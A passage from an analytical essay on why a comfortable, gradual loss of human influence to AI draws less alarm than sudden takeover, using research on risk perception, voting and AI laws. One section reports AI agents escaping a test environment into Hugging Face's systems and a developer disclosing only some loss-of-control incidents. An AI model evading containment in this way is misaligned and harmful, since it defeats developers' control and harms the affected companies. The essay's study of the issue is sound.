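Delay can matter even if voters judge every step correctly. By the time a voter who waits for severity 6 acts, the leader may have weakened the courts or the electoral commission. The same could be true of AI if people lost the means of changing course before the loss became obvious. But the comparison has limits, because voters can blame and remove an elected leader who undermines democracy, while they may have nobody in particular to remove if thousands of firms and agencies each delegate a little more to AI.

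### Misjudging exponential growth

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Trippenbach and colleagues list this bias as one psychological reason why warnings about AI fail to mobilise people. They cite experiments going back to 1975 and more recent work by Schonger and Sele, who found the bias even in highly educated people who knew about it.

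A company could run into this problem if AI's share of its decisions doubled every year, from 1% to 2%, 4% and then 8%. A manager who expected the latest increase of 4 percentage points to repeat each year would predict a share of 20% three years later, but continued doubling would bring it to 64%. If she planned to discuss the matter when AI reached 25%, it would pass that point more than a year earlier than she expected.

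The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is a poor explanation for why people would find a gradual loss of influence less urgent than a sudden takeover. Trippenbach and his co-authors apply this bias to AI that speeds up its own improvement, which is at least as important in stories of sudden takeover. The bias may therefore lead people to underrate both risks.

Assuming that the same amount of influence is lost every year can also make people too pessimistic. In the imaginary office, staff lost the ability to overturn 50 decisions in the first year. If the manager assumed that they would lose another 50 every year, she would expect them to control only 250 by year 15, but the real figure would be 463. Her error depends on how the yearly loss changes over time, which nobody has measured for human influence over institutions.

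### Making a slow trend visible

People are much better at recognising a slow change when they see all of it. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of presenting a slow change to 799 participants. Everyone read about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake for skating. Half then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and the other half saw a graph of whether the lake had frozen in each of those years. The trend was equally strong in both graphs.

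Participants who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperatures. They also thought the temperature had changed more, though they had not seen any temperatures. The gap was similar with records from five real lakes (7.8 versus 6.7), and it remained when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph.

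Part of the difference came from an illusion of sudden change. In a follow-up experiment, 73% of people who saw a lake record thought it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, even though the researchers had generated all the data with a constant rate of change. People who thought they saw a shift also rated the impact of climate change higher. This fits the idea that abrupt changes seem more serious than gradual ones, though these people may have differed from the others in other ways.

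When Liu and colleagues added a group that received no climate information, people who saw either kind of graph, including the less dramatic one, perceived a greater impact than that group did. This helps reconcile their results with the study of tweets. People who tweeted about the weather had mainly their own recent experience to draw on, whereas these participants saw eighty years of data at a glance. People may overlook slow change because they can't see it without a record, more than because they are indifferent to it.

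Someone would first have to create such a record for AI. Meteorologists were measuring temperatures long before most people worried about the climate, but an office has no comparable way to measure its staff's ability to overrule an AI system. Counting how often they overrule it would not be enough, because a year without reversals could mean either that staff have lost the ability or that the system made no decisions that needed reversing.

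A regular drill would be more informative. Once a year, the office could pick an important decision at random, have the staff try to reverse it and carry out an alternative, and record whether they succeeded. After fifteen years the manager would have a series of yes-or-no results much like the record of the frozen lake. She would need quite a few drills each year to detect a 5% annual fall early, but even a rough record would let her compare the present with the start.

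## How comfort and the absence of victims lower alarm

A record of lost control would not alarm people who thought the loss harmless. If the manager of the imaginary office showed her staff fifteen years of failed drills, they might answer that the AI system decides well, their pay has doubled and nobody has complained. They would be calm because nobody had been hurt and life had improved, whether the change had been fast or slow.

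### Dread without deaths

People fear some hazards far more than the number of deaths would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic traced most of the differences to two groups of characteristics, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and those where some people bear the risk while others get the benefit. Hazards seem unfamiliar when they are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both and bicycles low on both. Dread mattered more than unfamiliarity, and the more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted it regulated.

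Nobody appears to have surveyed people about where the two AI scenarios belong on these scales, but a rough placement is possible:

| | Sudden takeover | Comfortable loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Dread** | | |
| Deaths | Possibly everyone | None for a long time |
| Control | People plainly lose it | People lose it but may still seem to have it |
| Who benefits | Nobody | Most people, at least at first |
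| **Unfamiliarity** | | |
| Newness | No precedent | New as a whole, but made up of ordinary products and office software |
| Visibility | Obvious once it happens | Hard to see throughout |
| Delay before any harm | Short | Decades, or for ever |

A comfortable loss of influence has few of the features that make people dread a hazard. The exception is the loss of control, which people might not notice. A loss of this kind is also hard to see and slow to do harm, but those features don't necessarily reassure people. People dread radioactive waste, even though it is invisible and can take decades to make anyone ill, because they expect it to cause cancer. This suggests that comfort lowers alarm separately from slowness.

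But dread does not guarantee urgency either. Rogue AI has almost everything that Slovic associated with dread, yet it came last of the 20 harms in Anthropic's survey. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people push away reminders of their own death, and they also cite research in which both experts and the public considered catastrophic AI risks unlikely. Anthropic points out that the most common worries were near-term and concrete, and that each had a precedent in an earlier technology, such as dependence on smartphones. A comfortable loss of influence may therefore be both too mild to dread and too abstract to worry about in the way people worry about their jobs.

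### Nobody to pity and nobody to blame

Stories about particular people can attract attention that general warnings do not. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters about extinction and the international summit at Bletchley Park. They rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI, including Adam Raine's. We can't tell from one rise in searches which feature of Raine's story mattered, because it had a named victim but also involved a child's death and a product that many parents had at home.

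The evidence that people give more to help an identifiable victim is weaker than its fame suggests. In *Sympathy and callousness* (2007), Small, Loewenstein and Slovic let people donate up to $5 to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023) and found no such difference.

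Even if the effect is small, the more basic problem is that a comfortable loss of influence has no identifiable victim. A campaigner could tell the story of a planning officer whose judgement nobody asks for any more, but readers may envy her if she still has her salary and leaves work at three.

There may be nobody to blame, either. In a 2006 essay for the *Los Angeles Times*, Daniel Gilbert, one of the psychologists behind the blue dot experiments, considered why global warming failed to alarm people. He thought that people respond most strongly to threats that are intentional, offend their sense of right and wrong, are imminent and develop quickly. The first two would matter just as much if the climate changed overnight. Gilbert suspected that Americans would have made global warming their top priority if a brutal dictator had been inflicting it on them.

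*Climate change and moral judgement* (Markowitz and Shariff, 2012) gives six reasons why climate change fails to provoke moral outrage. One is that people judge unintended harm less harshly than deliberate harm, and nobody intends to warm the planet. Similarly, a thousand firms could each adopt a better AI system without any of them intending to reduce human influence. A sudden takeover would give people an obvious villain to blame, the AI itself.

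People can react weakly even when there is a culprit. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked a representative sample of Americans to choose between hypothetical candidates, some of whom held positions that violated democratic principles. Respondents punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and for underpaying their taxes than for undemocratic positions, although the candidate was equally to blame in every case. People seem to react more strongly to familiar personal wrongdoing than to damage to the system that lets them choose their leaders. Gradual disempowerment would be damage of that sort, but without a wrongdoer.

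Climate change also shows the limits of this explanation. Europeans and Americans in the Seismic Foundation's survey ranked climate change above AI as a problem, although climate change had no more of a villain in 2006 than AI has now. People can come to see an unintended harm as a moral issue, and they may find someone to blame for it. Only 15% of the people in Anthropic's survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, so the companies would be easy to blame if something went wrong, but in a comfortable future they might get the credit instead.

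### Approval while things go well

Voters tend to keep governments when the economy is doing well and remove them when it is doing badly, as Lewis-Beck and Stegmaier concluded from a large body of research in *Economic Determinants of Electoral Outcomes* (2000). If AI raised most people's incomes, the governments that had encouraged it would probably win votes. An opponent who wanted to slow it down would have to ask voters to give up some income for the sake of human influence that most of them hadn't missed.

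Such an election result would not prove that the voters were indifferent to their loss of influence. Each voter has one vote to judge wages, hospitals, schools and everything else, so a government can win comfortably while its supporters dislike some of what it does. But politicians would conclude from the result that the policy was popular.

Something similar may happen when individuals let an AI assistant think for them. *Who's in Charge?* used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, and for those in which users let the AI make moral judgements for them or take decisions that depended on their own values. Anthropic calls the danger severe when the AI's role is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises a person's own judgement.

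Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort a user's beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use.

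To find out how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had marked with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe potential to weaken people's judgement had a higher approval rate than average, for all three dangers. Approval was also above average when the transcript showed that a user had actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a partner or relative a message the AI had written and then telling the AI "it wasn't me".

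These ratings are weak evidence that people enjoy giving up control until it hurts them. The researchers identified many of the cases in which users had acted against their values by the regret those users expressed, so those conversations were almost certain to get low ratings. Users may have rated the rest highly simply because they were glad to get an answer. If someone asks whether her boyfriend is manipulative and likes the firm answer she gets, nobody knows how she would have rated a reply that helped her make up her own mind. People who rate conversations are also not typical users.

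Someone who doesn't realise that a conversation has misled her has no reason to complain about it, so her satisfaction doesn't show whether her judgement has suffered. Similarly, daily AI users' lack of worry about dependency may not show whether they are dependent.

Training AI systems on users' approval may not correct this either. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores an assistant's replies during training, on 360 prompts written to tempt the assistant into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring replies did not much change how often the assistant did so.

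### What people would pay to stay in charge

However, there is good evidence that people value control for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) designed an experiment to separate this value from the money that control can bring. Participants could make a decision about a project themselves or hand it to another person, whose interests might differ from theirs. Whoever decided also chose how much effort to pay for, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed. Each participant stated the minimum effort the other person would have to make for her to hand over the decision. At that minimum, she was indifferent between keeping the decision and handing it over.

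Later, the participants valued two lotteries with the same odds and prizes as keeping the decision and handing it over, but with no decision for anybody to make. Someone who cared only about the payoffs should have valued the lotteries equally, because she had been indifferent between the two options. Most people put a higher value on the lottery that matched handing over the decision, by about 17% on average. A participant who could keep the decision and face a prospect worth $100 to her would therefore typically have handed it over only for a prospect worth about $117.

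*Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) also reports research in which 86% of business owners and executives agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems, data and models they use should be a priority. They may want this control mainly to protect their profits, since 56% were concerned that competitors would benefit from AI trained on their company's data. When voters were asked to choose between two worries, they leaned towards AI disrupting the economy over AI falling out of human control.

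Each citizen has only a tiny share of influence over their country, unlike the control people can have over their own project or company. Yet people seem to value that influence highly. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. Each respondent compared seven pairs of imaginary societies and rated every society. The societies varied at random in whether they had free elections and public healthcare, how equal and how rich they were, whether effort or connections helped people get ahead, and how much the respondent would earn there.

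The random variation allowed the researchers to put a price on elections:

price of elections = (effect of free elections on a society's rating) ÷ (effect of one extra average income on its rating)

If free elections raised a society's rating by one point and an extra average income raised it by half a point, elections would be worth two average incomes. They were in fact worth 168% of the average income in Brazil, 219% in the United States and 236% in France. An American on an average income would have needed it to more than triple before she preferred a society without free elections.

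When two societies differed only in whether they had free elections, about 75% of people chose the democracy. The researchers estimated that personal and national income would both have to rise by about 400% in Brazil and France, and 500% in the United States, before most people preferred to live without elections. Even with no extra income, a slight majority of French respondents preferred a society without elections if it provided public healthcare and rewarded effort while the democracy did neither.

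These income figures are less reliable than they look because nobody in the experiment was offered anything close to a tripled income. The respondents' own incomes ranged only from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, and the researchers assumed that larger raises would have proportionally larger effects.

A later experiment tested much bigger differences. Adsera, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, surveyed people in eight countries in the spring of 2025 and offered them incomes from about 0.3 to 2.8 times the national average. They then estimated a price for each respondent. The median, the price in the middle when respondents are put in order, varied enormously:

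| Country | Median price of free elections, as a share of the average income |
|---|---|
| Argentina | 170% |
| United States | 119% |
| Mexico | 90% |
| South Africa | 80% |
| Philippines | 67% |
| India (urban) | 46% |
| Singapore | 41% |
| China (urban) | 27% |

In the invented economy where AI doubled people's incomes while their share of the total collapsed, someone on an average income would gain 100% of an average income. That is more than the median price of elections in every country in the table except Argentina and the United States. If people valued their other forms of influence as much as elections, a doubling of income might satisfy the typical respondent in the other six countries, but it would fall a little short in the United States.

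The price Americans put on elections, based on ratings, fell from 219% of the average income in the first survey to about 100% in the second. They may have come to value elections less, but the second survey also offered a wider range of incomes and described how safe each society was, so the drop may have come from these design changes.

The low prices in China and Singapore fit an old argument that governments can earn acceptance by providing order and growth instead of political freedom. But some respondents in China may have been careful about what they said, and the price was also low in India, which has held competitive elections for most of the time since independence. National differences seem to matter more for elections than for other goods. The country respondents lived in accounted for 54% of the explained variation in how much they valued elections, compared with about 30% each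 for how much they valued income and safety.

Getting richer does not seem to make people care less about elections. Adsera and colleagues found that elections had about the same effect on people's choices whether the imaginary society offered them a high or a low income. In most countries, people on high incomes would have needed an extra 50% to 100% of the average income to give up elections, compared with 20% to 50% for those on low incomes. They would have needed more because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. An increase from 2 to 2.5 times the average income, for example, hardly improved a society's rating. If AI made everyone rich, it could become harder to buy people's consent to losing their influence.

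### When nobody makes an offer

People may never get the chance to refuse, however. In the experiments on elections, respondents could see exactly what they would lose and what they would get for it. In gradual disempowerment, AI could raise incomes without anyone asking people to give up influence in return. The median American respondent in 2025 wanted 119% of an average income to go without elections. If she valued her influence over society just as highly, she would reject a doubled income in exchange for it. But if her income doubled over fifteen years by growing 4.7% a year, nobody would have asked her to agree to that exchange.

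Elections might also continue while people lose influence to AI. A respondent who would never agree to abolish elections may not object when ministers can no longer run the tax system without AI, because she can still vote the ministers out. Governments that weaken democracy today often keep elections too, and start with things voters guard less closely, such as independent courts and the right to protest.

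Voters' behaviour towards politicians suggests that valuing elections highly does not protect democracy against smaller losses. In an experiment by Graham and Svolik, a candidate who took an undemocratic position lost 11.7% of their vote share. The loss fell to 3.5% when the researchers looked only at contests with combinations of party and policy typical of real elections. Only about 13% of respondents would abandon their own party's candidate over an undemocratic position if that meant voting for the other party. The vast majority could tell democratic practices from undemocratic ones, so ignorance does not explain these results.

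A real election produced a similar result. On the eve of a 2017 vote for Montana's seat in the House of Representatives, one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik could compare postal votes with those cast on election day. Voters punished the candidate by switching parties only in politically moderate precincts.

Adserà and colleagues think the two lines of research are compatible because people tolerate small violations of democracy much more readily than the abolition of elections. They also conclude that leaders will find it hard to violate central democratic norms without losing supporters. That may be true of leaders who go too far in one step, but it is less reassuring about a long series of small changes.

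The laboratory result has a similar gap, because participants in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues started with the right to decide and kept it unless they agreed to give it up. In an office where the AI system decides unless somebody objects, staff have to make an effort to stay in charge. They may also want this less as the system improves. In Anthropic's survey, the better people thought AI could do a work task, the more willing they were to use it for that task. Still, even for the tasks they thought AI did best, nearly half wanted it to have no part in their own work.

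Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the matter. In it, people would lose a little control each round while their earnings rose, and they could pay at any time to get it back. Comfort would be less of a worry if they paid as readily as people who faced the whole loss at once. But if they paid only after their earnings fell, the high prices in the existing surveys would not help much to predict what people will do about AI.

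Many voters who rank other issues above AI already expect it to do harm, so comfort cannot explain why AI is such a low public priority today. Comfort could do more to lower alarm later. People now mostly fear painful outcomes from AI, above all losing their jobs. If rising incomes removed those fears, most people would also lose their main reasons for paying attention to AI.

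## Why governments act on incidents more readily than on gradual change

Governments can act without waiting for the public to become alarmed. Officials deal every day with matters that few voters have heard of, such as how much capital banks must hold. But they can't deal with everything at once, and they often choose what to work on next in response to a sudden disaster. Gradual disempowerment might never produce a disaster, at least while people remain comfortable.

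### How a problem reaches the agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments take up some problems and leave others alone for years. A new policy has a good chance only if officials see a condition as a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. These conditions develop largely independently. When they coincide, they open what Kingdon called a policy window, which usually closes soon.

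Officials may notice a problem because of a disaster or because a statistic gets worse. Unemployment attracts attention every month partly because governments count the unemployed. Nobody publishes a monthly figure for how much influence people have over institutions that use AI. And if an incident did create a chance to pass laws, legislators might have little to propose, since one doubt about gradual disempowerment is whether it has a good remedy.

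Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, described "focusing events" that can change an agenda in *After Disaster* (1997). These events are sudden and fairly rare. They do harm or reveal that worse harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn about them at roughly the same time, so anyone who would rather keep the issue quiet has little chance to prepare. An explosion at a chemical plant is one example. A comfortable loss of influence to AI hardly fits the description, and the companies that supply the AI might know what was happening years before the public did.

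Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call dangers of this slower kind creeping crises. A creeping crisis threatens widely shared values or systems that keep people alive. It develops over a long period, with smaller events along the way that serve as warnings. In *Understanding the Creeping Crisis*, Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard describe such crises as resisting a comprehensive response even though the public pays attention from time to time. Gradual disempowerment could therefore become widely known and still go unsolved.

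But calling something a creeping crisis doesn't show that the danger is real. Boin and colleagues accept that nobody fully understands how much disruption such a threat could cause. Many worries that come to nothing must look similar in their early years, and a government that treated them all as crises would have little time for anything else.

### Voters reward relief and ignore preparation

Politicians who prevent a disaster may get no credit for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal spending on natural disasters in more than 3,000 American counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes in counties where the government had spent more on disaster relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation, such as flood protection and earthquake contingency planning. Healy and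 Malhotra estimated that about $27,000 of relief won one extra vote.

Yet each extra dollar spent on preparation saved about $7.37 in damage in a single four-year election cycle. Disasters caused an average of $47 billion of damage per cycle. Spending 1% more on preparation over the previous two cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced that damage by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million.

The benefits continue after that, but flood walls wear out and money saved later is worth less than money saved now. Healy and Malhotra assumed an interest rate of 4% a year and wear of 6% a year, which together reduce the value of the saving by about a third with each cycle that passes:

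$5.00 + $3.39 + $2.30 + … ≈ $15

A dollar of preparation was worth about $15 in total. This is an average for the projects the government funded, and the next project would probably save less. Still, in the election cycle that ended in 2000, the government spent $34.50 per person on relief and only $1.59 on preparation, so it had plenty of room to shift some money to preparation.

The study gives little support to the obvious explanation that voters have short memories. Relief in the year before an election won about as much support as relief spread over three years. Voters also ignored preparation projects that a president started and finished within a single term, even though it should have been clear whom to credit.

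Who received the money mattered more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, but not relief shared by a whole community, such as clearing debris. They showed no sign of rewarding preparation of either kind, although so little preparation money went to individuals that the study provides little evidence about that case.

If voters treat AI in the same way, a government could win support by sending cheques to people who lose their jobs to it. Keeping those people's labour or consent necessary might win no votes, because the benefit would be shared rather than paid to individuals. The cheques would also make the loss of influence more comfortable. Voters told Blue Rose Research that they would rather the government created jobs than gave out money, but they may not vote that way.

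Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a later study suggesting that people oppose spending on preparation because they lack information about its benefits or misunderstand them, not because they have never lived through a disaster. This is a more hopeful reading of the disaster research, because campaigners can give people better information. With AI, though, they cannot yet tell voters how much a dollar of prevention would save, because nobody has an estimate like the one for floods.

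Even real disasters don't reliably lead governments to prepare for the next one. Healy and Malhotra found that disaster damage in a county did not significantly increase later spending on preparation there. Hurricane Katrina was an exception. Experts had warned in January 2005 that California's Central Valley was in danger of severe flooding, but large-scale action came only after Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control. The measure also won majorities in places that most of the work would not protect.

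Concern about flood protection seems to have faded quickly after Katrina, even in New Orleans. In late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, less than three years after the city flooded, only 2% of voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The first question allowed two answers, so the true fall was probably smaller.

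### What AI laws count as a catastrophe

Laws on advanced AI have mostly followed the same pattern. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that loss of control has rapidly become a focus for legislators, and gives examples from California, the US Senate and the European Union. Lawmakers have taken up one of the stranger-sounding risks from AI, but mainly in the form of a system that escapes the people in charge of it.

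California's law, which took the form of State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The definition has three parts, and a case must satisfy all of them:

- The model would contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property.
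- The harm would come "from a single incident".
- The model would be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has almost the same definition. The bill that rewrote the act, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same thresholds and also requires harm "arising from a single incident". An earlier version set the threshold for human harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

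Four invented cases show what these definitions include:

| Case | Enough harm? | Single incident? | Listed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent acting alone carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system escapes its developer and takes over a government, with no injuries and no loss of property | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems that have escaped control kill 60 people in 60 unrelated accidents | Only in total | No | Yes |
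| People lose their influence gradually and stay comfortable | No | No | No |

A comfortable loss of influence would not count under either law. Removing the words "single incident" would cover the 60 accidents but not the comfortable loss, which injures nobody. Removing the harm threshold as well would still not cover it, because the firms and agencies choose to use AI and the AI does what they ask, so no model needs to commit a crime or evade anyone's control.

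Legislators had sensible reasons to write the definitions this way. A company needs to know what it must assess, and a court can count deaths and dollars much more easily than it can measure influence. Both laws also apply to the developers of the most powerful models, so regulating a hospital or tax office that hands its decisions to AI would require a different kind of law.

The definitions may be hard to widen, though. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers the law covers, but "catastrophic risk" is not on its list. From 2028, New York's new oversight office can recommend changes to any part of that state's law. Legislators in either state could also amend the definition of catastrophic risk without waiting for advice.

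California will also start publishing a yearly summary of "critical safety incidents" in 2027. This could become the sort of statistic that Kingdon thought could draw attention to a problem. To qualify, an incident must involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely, so the number of incidents could stay at zero while people lose influence to AI without suffering.

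The European Union's rules can more easily cover gradual change. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, uses the Act's definition of "systemic risk". The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or require harm to come from a single incident. It includes foreseeable harm to "fundamental rights, or the society as a whole", if the risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely.

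Companies that sign the code must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A comfortable loss of influence would probably not qualify, because a bank, for example, could still shut down its AI system, even if doing so meant losing its customers to rivals.

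But companies must also look for other risks to society, and the code's examples include risks to democratic processes and from concentration of power. A developer could reasonably include gradual disempowerment among these risks. However, each developer assesses its own models, so if thousands of organisations used dozens of models from different companies, each developer might truthfully report that its products had made little difference.

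A developer would also rarely have to report a problem after releasing a model. The code's reporting rules, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, apply to events such as a death, a serious cybersecurity breach or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They also cover infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights. These might include a few episodes in a gradual loss of influence, but people can lose bargaining power without anyone infringing their rights.

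None of these definitions mentions gradual disempowerment by name, but researchers do treat it as a form of loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) places it at one end of a range, with an AI system rapidly copying itself out of its developer's reach at the other.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts with the backing of many governments, discusses related risks in its section on human autonomy. It warns that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and lead people to trust a system's output without checking it, and it discusses how AI companions affect loneliness. These are mostly risks to individuals rather than to people's collective influence.

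### What followed the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much like the events Birkland described, the breakout was sudden and unusual, affected a particular company, and suggested that something worse could happen.

California's response has the clearest link to the break-in. The state's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the attack, which he later called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). He announced the investigation in September, subpoenaed the company on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. The complaint centres on the break-in, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). In it, he asks for court orders to stop the alleged practices, financial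 penalties and the surrender of any profits made from them.

In a report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and said it was introducing more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. After California sued, the company argued that the case was about a problem that "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

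Other events are harder to attribute to the break-in. OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its training on 18 August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). The timing suggests a link but does not establish one. OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company said it paused this time because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

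On 29 September, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The Accord came about two months after the break-in, but the timing alone doesn't show that the break-in led to it. Governments had been discussing AI safety for years, and the Accord might have happened anyway.

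The break-in got this much attention although nobody died. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and that its other customer-facing models and data were unaffected. The reported damage was far below the thresholds in California's AI law, and the state relied instead on its much older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. A visible event with a named company behind it was apparently enough to make officials act, even with very little suffering.

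This suggests that governments can sometimes act on an issue that has no victims, so the lack of an event may be the bigger obstacle for comfortable disempowerment. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community or a large number of people share, and influence over one's own society could arguably be such a right. But the attorney general would have to show which company had interfered with it and how, and it would be difficult to sue a thousand firms that had each lawfully bought better software.

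The complaint also says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of AI agents during testing more than 80 times, but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of every incident it knew about, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If the complaint is right, dozens of incidents attracted no public attention until one dramatic case led officials to ask how many others there had been. A focusing event can reveal a trend in this way if somebody has kept a record and investigators ask for it.

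After an incident, governments are likely to ask about more events of the same kind. When agents escaped from a test, California wanted to know how often agents had escaped, and OpenAI built stronger barriers around its tests. These responses are reasonable and may reduce the risk of a sudden takeover, but they would not stop a company's managers from replacing its staff with a well-contained AI system.

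### Slow changes that governments did address

Officials do act on slow changes when they can see whom the changes hurt. Most state AI laws and proposals concern problems such as bias and discrimination, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Some states have also considered bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). Discrimination can go on for decades without any single disaster, but the people it hurts can complain that a machine refused them a loan, just as grieving parents can complain about harm from chatbots.

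Legislators can also write laws that cover harm done in small steps. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 requires larger employers in the United States to give workers 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. An employer generally can't avoid this by dismissing a few people at a time, because the law adds together separate layoffs at the same site within 90 days. A law on AI could add up harms in a similar way instead of requiring a single incident, but legislators would need a unit for measuring lost influence, and nobody has one as clear as a lost job.

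If governments responded to job losses by keeping people in work, they could slow gradual disempowerment without using the term. But officials who looked only at household incomes might think replacing lost wages worked just as well.

Industrialisation was a slow change, but governments responded to it on a large scale. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that advanced economies built welfare states, with unemployment insurance, pensions and public education, to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. Governments acted partly because workers could frighten them. Carvalho worries that AI could end the mutual dependence between workers and the owners of capital, which would give powerful people less reason to agree to such reforms.

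Most people become poor in his scenario, so it is much less comfortable than the one in which nobody suffers. A small elite also gains power, which officials may find easier to act on because there would be someone to blame and the public is already suspicious. In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. Two-thirds of respondents doubted that government policy would ensure AI was used appropriately.

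Governments' response to ozone depletion is the best evidence that they can act early on a slow change. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most spray cans containing these chemicals in 1978, before anyone had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica. Governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons worldwide in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, well before most of the harm would have occurred.

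British scientists had announced the Antarctic hole two years before the treaty, to widespread alarm, so the treaty isn't a pure case of action without a focusing event. The ban on spray cans is better evidence that governments can act without one, since it rested on a scientific argument about future damage. In both cases, governments had advantages that they would lack with AI. They could measure ozone directly, relatively few companies made the chemicals, and those companies could develop substitutes, so countries that gave up chlorofluorocarbons still had refrigerators. A country that limited AI might have to give up some of the income that made its people comfortable.

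Ozone depletion was slow and invisible, yet it led to a treaty. The case is less informative about changes that cause no suffering, because the governments that signed were trying to prevent skin cancer and crop damage, which even people who had never been ill could easily see reasons to avoid. A government that asked its citizens to give up income to prevent a comfortable loss of influence would first have to persuade them that they were losing something worth keeping.

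## How bad the loss would be if nobody suffered

Some people doubt that citizens in a comfortable future would have lost anything worth keeping. If they are right, the size of the loss (*L* in the formula for urgency) is small, and there is little reason to hurry even if the outcome is likely. Researchers often leave this question open. Bales, for example, examines whether AI would disempower people but mostly sets aside whether that would be undesirable.

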